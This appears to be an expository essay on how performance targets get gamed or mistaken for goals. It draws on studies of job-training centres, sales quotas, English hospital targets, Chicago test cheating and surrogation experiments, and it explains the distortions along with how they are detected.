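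They found a decline, but not a decisive one. Their 2008 published version, *A general test for distortions in performance measures*, reports evidence consistent with distortion. Their later chapter in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) reports "some evidence", and *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Sloof and van Praag, 2015) describes the support as weak.

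According to the chapter, centres may have weakened the link. Some evidence suggests that they gave former trainees short-term help, such as transport allowances, to keep them in work until the follow-up date. The allowances may have done some good, but they used money that could have gone into training with a longer effect.

The link between the measures and the goal may have been weak from the start. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, in an earlier paper also called *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found that the programme's short-run measures were weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to its long-run effects. They also found that centres responded to the standards, but that choosing the most promising applicants produced only small gains or losses in efficiency.

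The correlation test can also mislead. If every centre inflated its figures by the same amount, the correlation would not change, however much money the centres wasted. The correlation could also weaken without any gaming, for example because the local economy changed or an improvement made the centres more alike.

Sloof and van Praag applied the test to listed American firms that had begun, mostly in the mid-1990s, to pay their top executives partly on Economic Value Added, a measure of profit after a charge for the capital used. They tried to account for changes in the economy with a difference-in-differences approach, which compares the change in firms that adopted a scheme with the change over the same period in firms that did not. They concluded that the measure was distorted and led to gaming. But the firms had chosen the scheme themselves, and the researchers had to approximate the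 measure from accounting data because they couldn't see all the adjustments behind it. Together, the two studies give moderate support to the idea that rewarding a measure can weaken its link with the goal.

### How competition drives the distortion

Pressure to score well on a proxy often comes from competition as well as from a manager's bonus. In *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, Braganza (2019) simulated 100 agents competing on a proxy, who could be scientists, companies or teams. Each agent has its own level of talent, chooses how hard to work, and follows a practice somewhere between serving the goal and serving the proxy. Braganza represents the proxy and the goal as two arrows, much as Gibbons did with measure and value, and sets them 45 degrees apart in the main version.

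At that angle, an agent who works purely for the goal scores 71 per cent as much on the proxy as one who works equally hard purely for the proxy. To match that score, the goal-oriented agent has to put in 41 per cent more effort, which doubles the cost because the model's cost of effort rises with the square of effort.

In each round, agents adjust their effort based on the current rankings. Each agent below a cut-off then has a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by a newcomer, who copies a randomly chosen winner's practice with small changes. The level of competition is the share of agents below the cut-off, so at 90 per cent only the top tenth are safe.

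Distortion spreads in two ways. Some goal-oriented agents see that reaching the cut-off would take too much effort, so they try less hard. Others lose their places to newcomers who have copied winners who are more proxy-oriented. Some of the losers are highly talented and contribute more to the goal than many of the winners. In the basic version of the model, agents can't choose their practice, so the population drifts towards the proxy without any agent deciding to game it.

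Some competition helps, because without it agents make little effort. After 100 rounds, contributions to the goal stopped improving above about 40 per cent competition, whereas proxy scores were highest at about 60 per cent. A manager who used proxy scores to set the level of competition would therefore set it too high.

Over 10,000 rounds, the drift stopped short of pure proxy-chasing, at about the same point whatever the level of competition. Competition mainly affected how fast the agents got there. The stopping point depended on how much of the goal the proxy captured and how much satisfaction agents took in serving the goal for its own sake. An earlier model by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath didn't include this satisfaction, and it ended with the worst possible practices. When Braganza let agents choose their practices, the agents settled about twice as far from pure proxy-chasing,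 because they could act on what they cared about.

The "inevitable" in Braganza's title depends on the assumptions that the proxy alone determines who survives and that newcomers copy the survivors. Where senior colleagues can judge the work directly and train newcomers accordingly, the drift should be slower. The simulation reproduces patterns from laboratory contests, such as people working hardest under moderate competition. But this is better evidence for its account of effort than for its account of how practices change. Braganza also notes a lack of contest experiments in which people divide their effort between several tasks.

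The limit on the drift also depends on people taking the same satisfaction in good work however fierce the competition becomes. If rewards reduce that satisfaction, as Austin thinks they usually do, competition would affect how far the drift goes as well as how fast.

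## How people hit targets without improving results

People in real organisations often game metrics on purpose, unlike the agents in Braganza's basic simulation. Most of this gaming uses one of five techniques. Each technique leaves a trace in the data, but honest work can leave a similar one.

| Technique | Trace in the data | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding just past a threshold | Many results just over the line, few just short of it | People try harder when they are close |
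| Moving results across a deadline | A surge before the deadline and a dip after it | Seasonal demand |
| Choosing easy cases | The success rate rises, but so does the share of people likely to succeed anyway | A different mix of people applied |
| Redefining what counts | One category grows or shrinks while the underlying activity stays the same | The old definition was poor |
| Falsifying records | Figures disagree with an independent record, or nobody can reproduce them | Clerical error |

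### Crowding just past a threshold

When a target has a cut-off, a near miss counts as a failure and a bare pass as a success, so people just below the cut-off have a strong reason to gain a little more. People well above it have little reason to stay there and may even have a reason to come down. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) recall that Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a sensible factory director would beat the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25.

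Sales figures cluster just above targets. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, analysed records from 244 firms that used the same online service to calculate sales pay. Salespeople in these firms had quotas, which are sales levels that earn a bonus or a higher rate of commission. They beat nearly four times as many quotas by 5 per cent or less as they missed by the same margin.

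That ratio doesn't show how people reached the target. A salesperson who is 2 per cent short in December might call ten more customers, offer a customer a needless discount, or persuade the manager to lower the quota. Only the extra calls are the improvement the firm wanted. Any minimum count, including a quota of queries to an AI tool, can produce the same crowding.

The way results cluster around a target sometimes helps to identify the cause. English ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes. If crews drive as fast as they can, the number of arrivals should fall smoothly with each extra minute. Bevan and Hood show a service where arrivals instead spiked at 8 minutes and dropped sharply just after, which strongly implies that someone had changed times between 8 and 9 minutes. An official inquiry found evidence of such "corrections" in a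 third of ambulance trusts, the local bodies that ran the services.

Waiting times in emergency departments also peaked at the four-hour target, though much less sharply. This peak is harder to interpret because staff can see who has been waiting for three and a half hours and hurry to treat them.

### Moving results across a deadline

A salesperson who needs one more order by 31 December can try to bring forward an order due in January. This raises the firm's sales for the year but lowers them at the start of the next. Benson describes a 1998 study in which Paul Oyer looked for this pattern in the accounts of American manufacturers. Firms in the same industry share the same busy seasons but often end their financial years in different months, so Oyer could separate the effect of the deadline from that of the season. Sales rose in the last quarter of a firm's own financial year and were unusually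 low at the start of the year. Salespeople may have pulled orders forward or relaxed after the deadline, and company accounts don't show which.

*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) uses internal data from a large vendor of business software, which paid a higher commission rate the more a salesperson sold in a quarter. Suppose such a scheme pays 2 per cent on the first $1 million of sales and 10 per cent on anything above it. Two $1 million deals earn the salesperson $40,000 if they close in separate quarters, but $120,000 if they close in the same one. The salesperson could give the second customer a 10 per cent discount for signing early and still earn $110,000. The firm would lose $100,000 in revenue and pay an extra $70,000 in commission.

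The vendor's salespeople did much the same, agreeing to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would increase their own pay. Larkin estimated that the mispricing cost 6 to 8 per cent of revenue. The discounts are better evidence of gaming than a surge in sales, because harder work would not explain why prices moved with the salesperson's commission.

Staff can also choose when to record a failure. In the US job-training programme that Courty and Marschke studied, a centre originally reported whether a trainee had a job on the day it closed the case. Under an earlier programme, some centres had avoided reporting failures by keeping cases open for two or three years after last seeing the trainee. The Department of Labor therefore required centres to close a case after 90 days without training.

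Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe how centres used the 90 days. If a trainee had a job when the course ended, the centre typically closed the case that day. Otherwise, it closed the case as soon as the trainee found work, or on the last permitted day if they hadn't. If centres had been required to report on the final day of training, their employment rates would have been about 20 per cent lower.

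Some of that 20 per cent reflects real success, since a trainee who finds work a month after a course may well have found it because of the course. It is harder to defend how centres handled the unemployed trainees still on their books at the end of the financial year, when they could choose which year's figures to put them in. A centre that was far above or hopelessly below its standard tended to close these cases at once, because a few more failures would not affect its award. A centre only just above the standard had reason to hold them over, regardless of what the trainees needed.

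Centres that did this most had the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, conclude that the practice harmed the programme's real goal, and they suspect that monitoring the caseload took up staff time. But weak centres may have had more reason to manage their figures, which would make the damage look larger than it was.

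### Choosing easy cases

An organisation can raise its success rate by choosing people who are likely to succeed without its help. Detecting this requires information about people from before they receive help. Suppose the age, education and work history of a job-training centre's trainees suggest that 50 per cent would have found jobs without it, and 55 per cent find jobs. The next year, the centre takes trainees of whom an estimated 60 per cent would have found jobs anyway, and 65 per cent do. Its success rate has risen by ten points, but the share of trainees who found jobs because of the centre is still five per cent.

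Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied employment programmes as their contracts moved from partly to wholly performance-based pay. Providers selected easier clients, but this had little effect on the programmes' results. Among more employable people, wholly performance-based pay appeared to increase the number who got jobs, which the contracts paid for, but not how long the jobs lasted.

The US Department of Labor tried to remove the advantage of choosing easy cases by adjusting each training centre's standard for its trainees and local job market. This works only for the characteristics in the formula, so a centre can still gain an advantage by picking applicants who seem unusually determined in interviews.

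Bevan and Hood report anecdotal evidence that surgeons became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients once the health service published death rates, although these patients often stood to gain most. About 2 per cent of patients died, so one extra death would raise the rate by half for a surgeon who did 100 operations a year. A researcher who looked only at patients who had surgery would see the death rate improve and miss the harm to those whom surgeons had turned away.

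Ambulance services could favour easy cases by choosing where to base their crews. There were strong allegations that some had moved depots from the countryside into towns, where crews could reach more people within 8 minutes. This would shift effort towards town residents, who would get a faster service, at the expense of rural patients.

### Redefining what counts

The 8-minute target applied only to emergencies that ambulance trusts classified as life-threatening. Some trusts put fewer than 10 per cent of their emergency calls in this category and others more than 50 per cent. Local differences in health are unlikely to explain a gap that wide, but the rules were ambiguous, so the gap alone doesn't prove that anyone chose a definition to meet the target. In some cases, the classification led crews to give people in urgent need a lower priority than less serious cases in the top category.

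Family doctors in England had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair, then prime minister, that many practices had responded by refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. Every appointment would meet the target, but a patient who wanted to come in the following week would have to ring again. Software teams can also hit a target without getting more done if managers set targets for the estimated size of the work they finish, because the teams make the estimates and can raise them.

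A redefinition is easiest to detect when it happens suddenly. If the share of calls in one category jumps in the month a target begins, while the number of calls and the patients' diagnoses stay the same, the population has probably not changed. This check requires figures from before the target, and it doesn't show whether the new definition is better or just convenient.

### Falsifying records

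In 2001, the UK's National Audit Office found that nine trusts in England had inappropriately adjusted their hospital waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Junior staff had made some of the changes by following an incorrect procedure, but others looked deliberate. Auditors then made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three.

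In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt developed a way to look for falsified test answers without visiting schools. They used every answer that Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on a standardised test between 1993 and 2000. A teacher who alters answer sheets in a hurry is likely to fill in the same run of questions for many pupils. It is suspicious, for example, if fifteen pupils in a weak class all get the five hardest questions right, and those questions come last on the test.

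Cheating can leave strange runs of answers, and it makes scores jump one year and stall or fall the next, since the pupils haven't learned anything extra. Either sign can have an innocent cause, and in ordinary classrooms the two were almost unrelated. But in some classrooms they occurred together far more often than chance would allow. Jacob and Levitt used this excess to estimate that serious cheating by teachers or administrators took place in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year.

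The true figure is probably higher. When Jacob and Levitt simulated teachers who cheated crudely, by correcting six answers for half the class, their method caught fewer than 60 per cent of cases. It wrongly flagged only about 2 per cent of simulated good teachers with equal gains.

In 2002 the Chicago school authorities let them test the method by giving more than 100 classrooms a second exam a few weeks after the first, under conditions that prevented cheating. The reading results, in points gained since the previous year, were:

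| Classrooms | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers but no unusual gain | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain but no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The average gain across the city was 14.3 points. On a retest, the suspected cheats lost more than half of their gain, while the teachers with large but unsuspicious gains kept all of theirs. A second group of suspected cheats had looked unremarkable on the original test, but their pupils had learned about half as much as usual, and someone had apparently covered it up.

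Cheating also increased when low scores carried penalties. From 1996, Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached national norms in reading, and soon afterwards it began to hold back pupils in certain grades who missed minimum scores. Together, the two policies raised the rate of suspected cheating by about one percentage point in classrooms whose earlier scores were one standard deviation below average. This was a large increase, because the average rate on any one subject test was 1.1 per cent by the strictest definition. The rate did not change significantly in stronger classrooms, where few pupils or schools were at risk from either policy.

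### Managers with targets of their own

Closer supervision is the usual remedy for a salesperson or teacher who cheats, but supervisors often have targets too. In Benson's data, a sales manager's results were mostly the combined sales of the team. When one member of the team sells little, the firm would usually like to replace that person, but a new recruit takes months to build a list of customers. A manager just short of quota towards the end of the year therefore needs even a weak seller's orders.

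The data covered 7,492 managers and 61,092 of their staff. Benson looked at the weakest quarter of sellers and estimated whether each one's sales would decide if the manager met the annual quota. Late in the year, turnover among these sellers was 5.6 per cent if the manager needed their sales to meet the quota. It was 18.6 per cent if the manager was going to miss the quota anyway, and 22.2 per cent if the manager would meet it without them. In the first month of the new year, turnover was higher among the sellers whom managers had needed.

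Once Benson excluded sellers whose own manager needed them, departures no longer dipped when a neighbouring manager in the same firm was close to quota. If bad trading conditions had been affecting both quotas and departures, departures would still have dipped.

Managers near their own quota were also more likely to lower their staff's quotas in the tenth and eleventh months of the year. A lower quota can put a bonus back within a salesperson's reach and bring in a few more orders before the deadline. But salespeople also learn that a slow start may earn them an easier target.

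Benson attributes only 13 per cent of the cuts in quotas, and 15 per cent of the decisions to keep weak sellers, to the managers' own quotas. But the published version, Benson (2015), adds that most of the weak sellers stayed indefinitely, so a manager's interest in one year's figures could affect the firm for much longer. The firm leaves these decisions to managers because they know better than head office whether a salesperson lacks ability or has had bad luck, which also makes the decisions hard for the firm to challenge.

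Senior executives have similar reasons to protect a number. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. Most said they would avoid starting a project worth more than it cost if it meant missing analysts' earnings forecast for the quarter. As many as 78 per cent would sacrifice economic value to keep earnings smooth.

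To meet a target, executives surveyed by Graham and colleagues preferred measures such as delaying a project over adjusting the accounts, even where accounting rules allowed the adjustment. A project that nobody starts leaves no entry for an auditor to question. The survey recorded what executives said they would do, so it doesn't show how much value firms lost. Some of the sacrifices may also have been reasonable for shareholders, because executives expected the market to react severely to a missed target.

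Pressure from managers at the American bank Wells Fargo led staff to falsify records. In September 2016, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced that employees trying to meet sales targets had opened more than two million deposit and credit-card accounts that customers may not have authorised. The bureau fined the bank $100 million, and in 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations. According to the statement of facts in that settlement, leaders of its retail division had known about such practices as early as 2002 and had kept up the pressure to sell. Staff called the practices "gaming", but opening an account without the customer's consent creates a false record.

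*Rotten Apples* also found signs that cheating was coordinated above the level of individual teachers, since cheating on a subject was more likely in one classroom when it also occurred in others at the same school. *Bad Apples or Bad Orchards?*, an organisational analysis of test cheating, concludes that large scandals tend to arise when school and district leaders organise the cheating.

Leaders can also avoid checking for gaming. Bevan and Hood point out that nobody systematically audited the English health figures, although much of the data came from the organisations under assessment and ministers wanted to report success. Soviet supervisors likewise tolerated or encouraged gaming because their own superiors judged them by the same output figures.

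### Hospital waiting times that did fall

The best evidence that a target can work comes from the same English health service. In 2000 the government announced that by March 2001 no patient should wait more than 18 months for planned hospital treatment. It then lowered the limit in stages, to six months by the end of 2005. Under this regime, which Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror", the government published each hospital's results. Managers of poor performers could lose their jobs, while successful managers gained more freedom to run their hospitals.

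*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland, which had shared England's health policy until 1999 but did not adopt the regime. Relative to Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days and the wait that only one patient in ten exceeded fell by 55 days, while the shortest waits rose by about a day.

Propper and colleagues then looked for ways hospitals might have achieved this without helping patients. Waits did not cluster just below the limit, probably because the limit kept falling and a patient just inside it one year would breach it the next. Planned admissions rose by about 11 per cent relative to Scotland, so hospitals did not cut waits by treating fewer people. They found no effect on the number of emergency admissions or the length of hospital stays. It was unclear whether the most urgent patients waited longer,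 because the two countries were already diverging on that measure before the policy.

Hospitals took some patients off the waiting list. They could suspend patients who were not ready for treatment or remove those who no longer needed it, and neither group counted towards the target. For each percentage-point increase in the share of a hospital's waiting patients who were about to breach the limit, suspensions rose by about 2 per cent, removals by nearly 3 per cent and admissions by just under 1 per cent. Because admissions were far more numerous to begin with, the extra admissions still outnumbered the extra suspensions and removals combined.

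There is no sign in the death rates that the target harmed patients. The death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points in England relative to Scotland, and by 2.1 points among emergency heart-attack patients. But within England, death rates were no higher or lower at hospitals under more pressure from the target, so the target probably didn't cause the improvement.

Propper and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are crude and cover only patients who received treatment, so they could not follow people whom hospitals had removed from the list. Measures such as death rates would also not have shown the most serious harm that Bevan and Hood report, which involved a different target. A major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as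 a result.

The emergency-department figures suggest that waits did get shorter, but that hospitals also exaggerated the improvement. The share of surveyed patients who reported a stay of under four hours rose from 69 per cent in 2002/03 to 77 per cent two years later, when the official figure, based on hospital records, was 96 per cent.

### What separated the two kinds of case

Some targets produced better results than others, and the severity of the threat does not explain why. English hospital managers could lose their jobs, and waiting times fell. Chicago threatened to replace the staff of failing schools, and cheating rose even though no elementary school had its staff replaced during the period studied.

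A more plausible difference is how hard it was to achieve the real result compared with faking it. A teacher can alter a set of answer sheets in an afternoon but can't make up for several years of poor reading in the months before a test. Access mattered in Chicago, where suspected cheating was more common when teachers gave the exam to their own pupils. English hospitals had years of notice and extra money, and they could shorten waits by treating more people. Propper and colleagues suggest that the notice and the money both helped by letting hospitals reorganise their work instead of looking for a quick fix.

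The waiting-time target was also close to something patients wanted. A shorter wait benefits patients directly, whereas a bank account has no value to a customer who didn't ask for it. Propper and colleagues think hospital staff may have worked harder without extra pay because wide agreement that waits were too long gave them a shared mission. If so, the target drew on the kind of internal motivation that Austin expected measurement to weaken.

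These explanations fit the cases, but nobody has tested them against each other. The English hospitals had the notice, the money and the shared purpose, so we can't tell from their success which of the three were necessary.

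## How managers come to treat the measure as the goal

Staff at Wells Fargo who talked of "gaming" knew that an unwanted account did not mean a satisfied customer. Managers can lose sight of this difference without meaning to deceive anyone. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, named this surrogation, which means coming to treat a measure as the thing it measures. The accounting theorist Yuji Ijiri had earlier used the word "surrogates" for figures that convey information about something else.

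Suppose a firm decides to compete by keeping its customers satisfied. It sends out a survey and puts the average score in a monthly report. Managers open their meetings with the score, and the firm later ties their bonuses to it. After a year or two, a manager has to choose between spending money on fixing a fault that annoys customers and on reminding the happiest customers to fill in the survey. The manager chooses the reminders, the score goes up, and the manager sincerely believes that customers are better off.

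Choi and colleagues explain managers' tendency to treat the measure as the goal with attribute substitution, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick. People who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing the switch. For example, a manager trying to judge whether customers are satisfied may instead check whether the satisfaction score has gone up.

The brain-imaging experiment in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* fits this account. Brain regions that responded more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to measures than to strategies. Longer response times and greater brain activity were associated with less surrogation. This suggests that people can resist the shortcut with effort, but it doesn't prove that effort caused the difference.

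### Pay tied to a single measure

In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that participants acting as managers were most prone to surrogation, or treating a measure as if it were the strategy itself, when their pay depended on a single measure of the strategy, and less prone when it depended on several. They continued to do this after the researchers removed the incentive, and even when it meant giving up money, so self-interest alone does not explain the behavior.

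Using several measures may help because they sometimes conflict. If the survey score rises while more customers cancel their contracts, the manager has to ask what each figure is supposed to represent.

Pay makes surrogation worse, but people can surrogate without it. In a later experiment by Paul Black and three colleagues, participants favoured a measure simply because they had received it, although the researchers had told them that it mattered no more or less to their pay than other measures.

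Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online workers to play the general manager of a town's water treatment plant. They chose among nine ways of cutting costs, all of which kept water quality within the acceptable range but might lower it. Half received a fixed payment worth $5, and the other half received 20 per cent of the savings. On a scale where higher numbers meant more surrogation (treating the measure as the goal), the bonus group averaged 6.98 and the fixed-pay group 4.56, a gap of about one standard deviation. Participants who read that the city council was rigid and controlling averaged 6.03, against 5.58 for those who read that it was flexible, but this difference was not significant.

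The large gap between the pay groups is weak evidence of surrogation. The bonus paid people for choosing larger savings, so a participant who wanted the money would have made the same choice even while understanding that the water might suffer. Akinyele also gives the example of lecturers who raise students' grades late in the semester because they know that student evaluations will affect how the university judges them. These lecturers are knowingly gaming the evaluations.

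### Chess players and their bosses

The accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley found a better way to separate belief from self-interest, as Strategic Finance's *let me explain!* describes. Experienced chess players looked at boards from unfinished games and bet on which side would win. They also saw each game's material count, which compares the pieces left on the board but ignores their positions. The engine score is a better guide to who is winning because it accounts for both pieces and position.

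In one game, for example, the engine score was 4.34 and the material count was 4. In another, the engine score was 4.36 but the material count was 0, because the leading side's advantage was entirely positional. A good player should bet about the same on both. Bentley measured bias as the average bet on games with a material advantage minus the average bet on games with a positional one.

The players first bet for themselves on ten boards. They then bet on behalf of a boss, who split a bonus among four of them. The boss saw their bets and the material count, but not the board or the result. Finally, the players bet for themselves again. The players wrote a few sentences to explain each bet, but only half of them knew that the boss would read the explanations.

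Players whose explanations the boss would not read became more biased under supervision. Showing more bias was a sensible way to please a boss who could judge them only by the material count. But they stayed biased after the boss had gone, when it could only cost them money. Players whose boss did read their explanations bet much as they had before. Both groups wrote explanations, so writing them can't account for the difference.

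So a person can begin by gaming a measure and end up believing in it. Bentley argues that people who keep acting as if a measure matters come to believe it does, because acting against their beliefs is uncomfortable. In support, he found that explanations made more difference to people who strongly prefer consistency. But habit could also explain some of the leftover bias, and a single experiment can't show whether the bias would last for months in a firm. Strategic Finance adds that promotion could spread this bias, as people who rose by the measure teach their staff that the measure is what counts.

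### What else reduced surrogation

Choi, Hecht and Tayler returned to the subject in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) and found that participants who chose the strategy themselves surrogated less. To the researchers' surprise, participants who only deliberated about the strategy did not surrogate less. They concluded that taking part in the actual choice appeared to be both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation.

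Calling the choice of strategy "necessary" is too strong, because Bentley's players chose no strategy and explanations still protected them from treating the measure as the goal. The finding about choosing a strategy also offers little help to most managers, because someone above them makes that choice. On this evidence, a firm that consults its branch managers at length but decides at head office would get little protection from the consultation.

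In *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), Mandy Cheng, Linda Chang and Kelly Wang asked participants to make decisions about product innovation. A more flexible measurement system significantly reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and when investing in one thing meant giving up another.

### Surrogation in working organisations

Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments in which people play managers for about an hour. Field studies show that measures steer managers' attention, but they provide less evidence on whether managers confuse the measure with the goal.

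In *Information, Incentives, and Attention*, Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang ran a field experiment in a large retail chain, varying whether store managers received information about a profit figure and whether their pay depended on it. Each change raised profits significantly. The researchers found no extra gain from combining them, although standard theory predicts one because a bonus gives managers a reason to use the information. Either change seems to have been enough to turn managers' attention to profit. A shop exists largely to make a profit, so a manager who treats the profit figure as the goal loses much less than one who treats a survey score that way.

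This result fits the argument in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, which responds to the backlash against metrics by arguing that the best strategies increasingly have the best metrics. In a field study of 27 executives and middle managers, Jeff Reinking and two colleagues found that some executives deliberately encouraged surrogation by designing dashboards so that managers below them would treat the measures as the strategy. Those managers thought the dashboards improved performance, but their opinion doesn't establish that it did improve.

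Using several measures also doesn't guarantee that managers will balance them. *The Ambiguous Impact of Performance Measurement on Service Quality* reports interviews with managers of service units, whose measures ranged from sick leave and staff turnover to errors in handling medication. One manager, asked to rank the ten most important, replied that "it is budget and economy from number one to ten". The managers wanted to measure what mattered but couldn't see how. They knew their superiors cared about the budget, but they didn't mistake it for good service.

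Managers in other firms keep the larger goal in view. FM magazine's *Ways managers can use company values to frame performance metrics* describes two case studies of medical-device makers, where managers had to reconcile competing demands on cost, quality and service. The values and stories surrounding the numbers could strongly influence their choices.

### How bad news gets lost on the way up

Senior managers are furthest from the work, so they depend most on the numbers. Each level of management condenses the reports it receives from below and sends a summary up.

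Condensing reports loses information even when everyone is honest. Suppose a firm has three divisions, each with three departments of three teams, and every manager reports a unit as on track if at least two of its three parts are. The chief executive can then receive a report that the firm is on track when only 8 of its 27 teams are. If the 8 on-track teams were scattered at random, this would happen about once in a thousand times, so honest summaries alone are unlikely to mislead a firm this badly.

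The greater danger is that managers leave things out. Their superiors judge them on the summaries they send up, so they have reason to hold back a problem they hope to fix before the next report. If problems have to go through three managers to reach the chief executive, only 51 per cent will get there even if each manager passes on 80 per cent of those they hear about.

The people with the most power over a measure have the least chance to notice that it has become misleading. A team leader whose survey score looks too good can talk to a few customers. A director three levels up sees only the score and a brief comment from someone whose bonus depends on it, conditions that strongly favor attribute substitution.

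After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the official inquiry and asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost. Working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman thought managers might have been trying to assure the government of NASA's success to keep its funding, or they might have sincerely believed their figure, which would mean they and their engineers had hardly communicated.

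### The performance paradox

Even an accurate measure can stop being useful while managers go on trusting it. In 1994 the management scholars Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta described the performance paradox, in which organisations keep replacing their performance measures with new ones that are only weakly related to the old. They argued that measures run down, gradually losing the power to tell good performers from bad.

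Scores can bunch together, as when nearly every student earns a 2.1 degree. This can happen because people improve, or because they learn to raise the number without improving. An organisation may also replace its low scorers with people who score well, or stop reporting differences in scores.

Suppose a firm scores its branches on service. The branches' true performance has a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. Real differences account for 100/(100 + 25), or 80 per cent, of the variance in scores. If the weaker branches later catch up, so that the true standard deviation falls to 2 while the error from luck stays the same, real differences account for only 4/(4 + 25), or 14 per cent. Every branch may be better than before, but a manager who gives a bonus to the top branch is now mostly rewarding luck.

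The firm then looks for a measure on which branches still differ. A measure that closely followed the old one would show the same small differences, so the firm will tend to pick one that captures something else. A manager promoted under the old measure may look mediocre under the new one without having changed. A manager who has come to equate the old score with service has little reason to notice that it now barely distinguishes branches, and may resist replacing it.

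Firms often respond to disappointing results by adding measures instead of replacing existing ones. *Structural versus Allocative Inefficiency Across Organizational Settings* (2026), a theoretical paper that draws on Meyer and Gupta, argues that each new performance indicator becomes another objective because managers build meetings around it, set targets for it and move resources in response to it. More measurement can therefore make performance worse. This is compatible with the findings of Choi and colleagues because their participants received several measures of one strategy, while a firm that adds measures of ten different things gives its managers ten goals.

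### Telling surrogation from gaming

A manager who sends survey reminders only to happy customers might be surrogating or gaming, and the score would look the same either way. To tell which, the firm could stop paying for the score. A manager who was gaming it should lose interest, while one who believes in it should keep trying to raise it, as Bentley's chess players did.

But managers may also carry on out of habit, so a better test would be for the firm to offer a prize for the most accurate private forecast of how many customers will renew their contracts. To win it, a manager who knows that the reminders inflated the score will forecast fewer renewals than the score implies, while a manager who has surrogated will trust the score and forecast too many.

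Secrecy is another clue that a manager is gaming a measure. Such a manager has reason to oppose an independent survey or hide how they chose the recipients, whereas one who thinks the score is the same thing as satisfaction may proudly describe the reminders in a staff newsletter. This evidence is weaker, because people also hide things out of embarrassment, and some gaming is so common that nobody bothers to hide it.

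Some people in an organisation may mistake a measure for the goal while others knowingly game it. Michael Harris and William Tayler argued in 2019 that leaders at Wells Fargo had let a cross-selling figure replace their strategy of building long-term relationships with customers. Surrogation doesn't explain the behaviour of staff who knowingly opened unwanted accounts. It could explain their leaders' behaviour, but the leaders had long known about the practice and may have just tolerated it. The bank's internal forecasts would be better evidence of what the leaders believed than their later statements. Forecasts that counted on income from accounts nobody used would suggest that the leaders believed the figure, rather than tolerating a practice they knew had inflated it.

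## Why organisations copy the visible parts of a management framework

A management method can become a proxy for performance, just as a survey score can. A board of directors can't easily see how well its executives run the firm, but it can see whether they use a method that successful firms use. Rewarding them for using it leads to cargo-cult adoption, because they then have reason to adopt the visible parts, such as job titles, meetings and certificates, whether or not the work improves.

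### The cargo-cult comparison and its critics

Richard Feynman, the physicist who later served on the Challenger inquiry, popularised the comparison in *Cargo Cult Science* (Feynman, 1974), an address to graduating students at the California Institute of Technology. He described Pacific islanders who had seen aircraft bring supplies during the Second World War and wanted the planes to return. They made runways, lit fires along the sides, and put a man in a hut with wooden headphones and bamboo antennas. Everything looked as it had before, but no planes landed.

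Feynman was criticising research that looked scientific. His best example was a 1937 experiment by a man named Young, who tried to train rats to go to the third door along a corridor from wherever they started. The rats kept going to the door where they had last found food. Young made the doors look alike, masked the smells and covered the corridor, but the rats could still tell the doors apart. He worked out that they were using the sound of the floor, so he set the corridor in sand. According to Feynman, later researchers went on running rats in the same kind of apparatus without the sand and other controls that made its results worth having.

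*Cargo Cult Software Engineering* (McConnell, 2000) applies the cargo-cult idea to software companies. Some admired organisations, such as NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, wrote many documents and held frequent meetings. Their imitators concluded that documents and meetings produce good software, when both were side effects of a few effective processes. Other firms required overtime in imitation of Microsoft, where programmers worked very long hours. McConnell thought Microsoft's programmers worked late because they loved the work and had strong support, so the imitators had mistaken an effect of motivation for its cause. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, in which a manager increases something that accompanied success but did not cause it. McConnell wrote from experience and offered no data on how many firms make the mistake.

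Anthropologists have largely abandoned the term "cargo cult". *Cargo cults* (Lindstrom, 2018) traces it to a 1945 letter-like article in a colonial news magazine, whose author used it as an insult and blamed the movements partly on Christian teaching about equality. The label lumped together scores of different movements across Melanesia, the island region north-east of Australia. Many followers hoped that ancestral spirits would send manufactured goods, but scholars have also interpreted "cargo" as respect, salvation or freedom from colonial rule. A few anthropologists still defend the term as useful for comparison.

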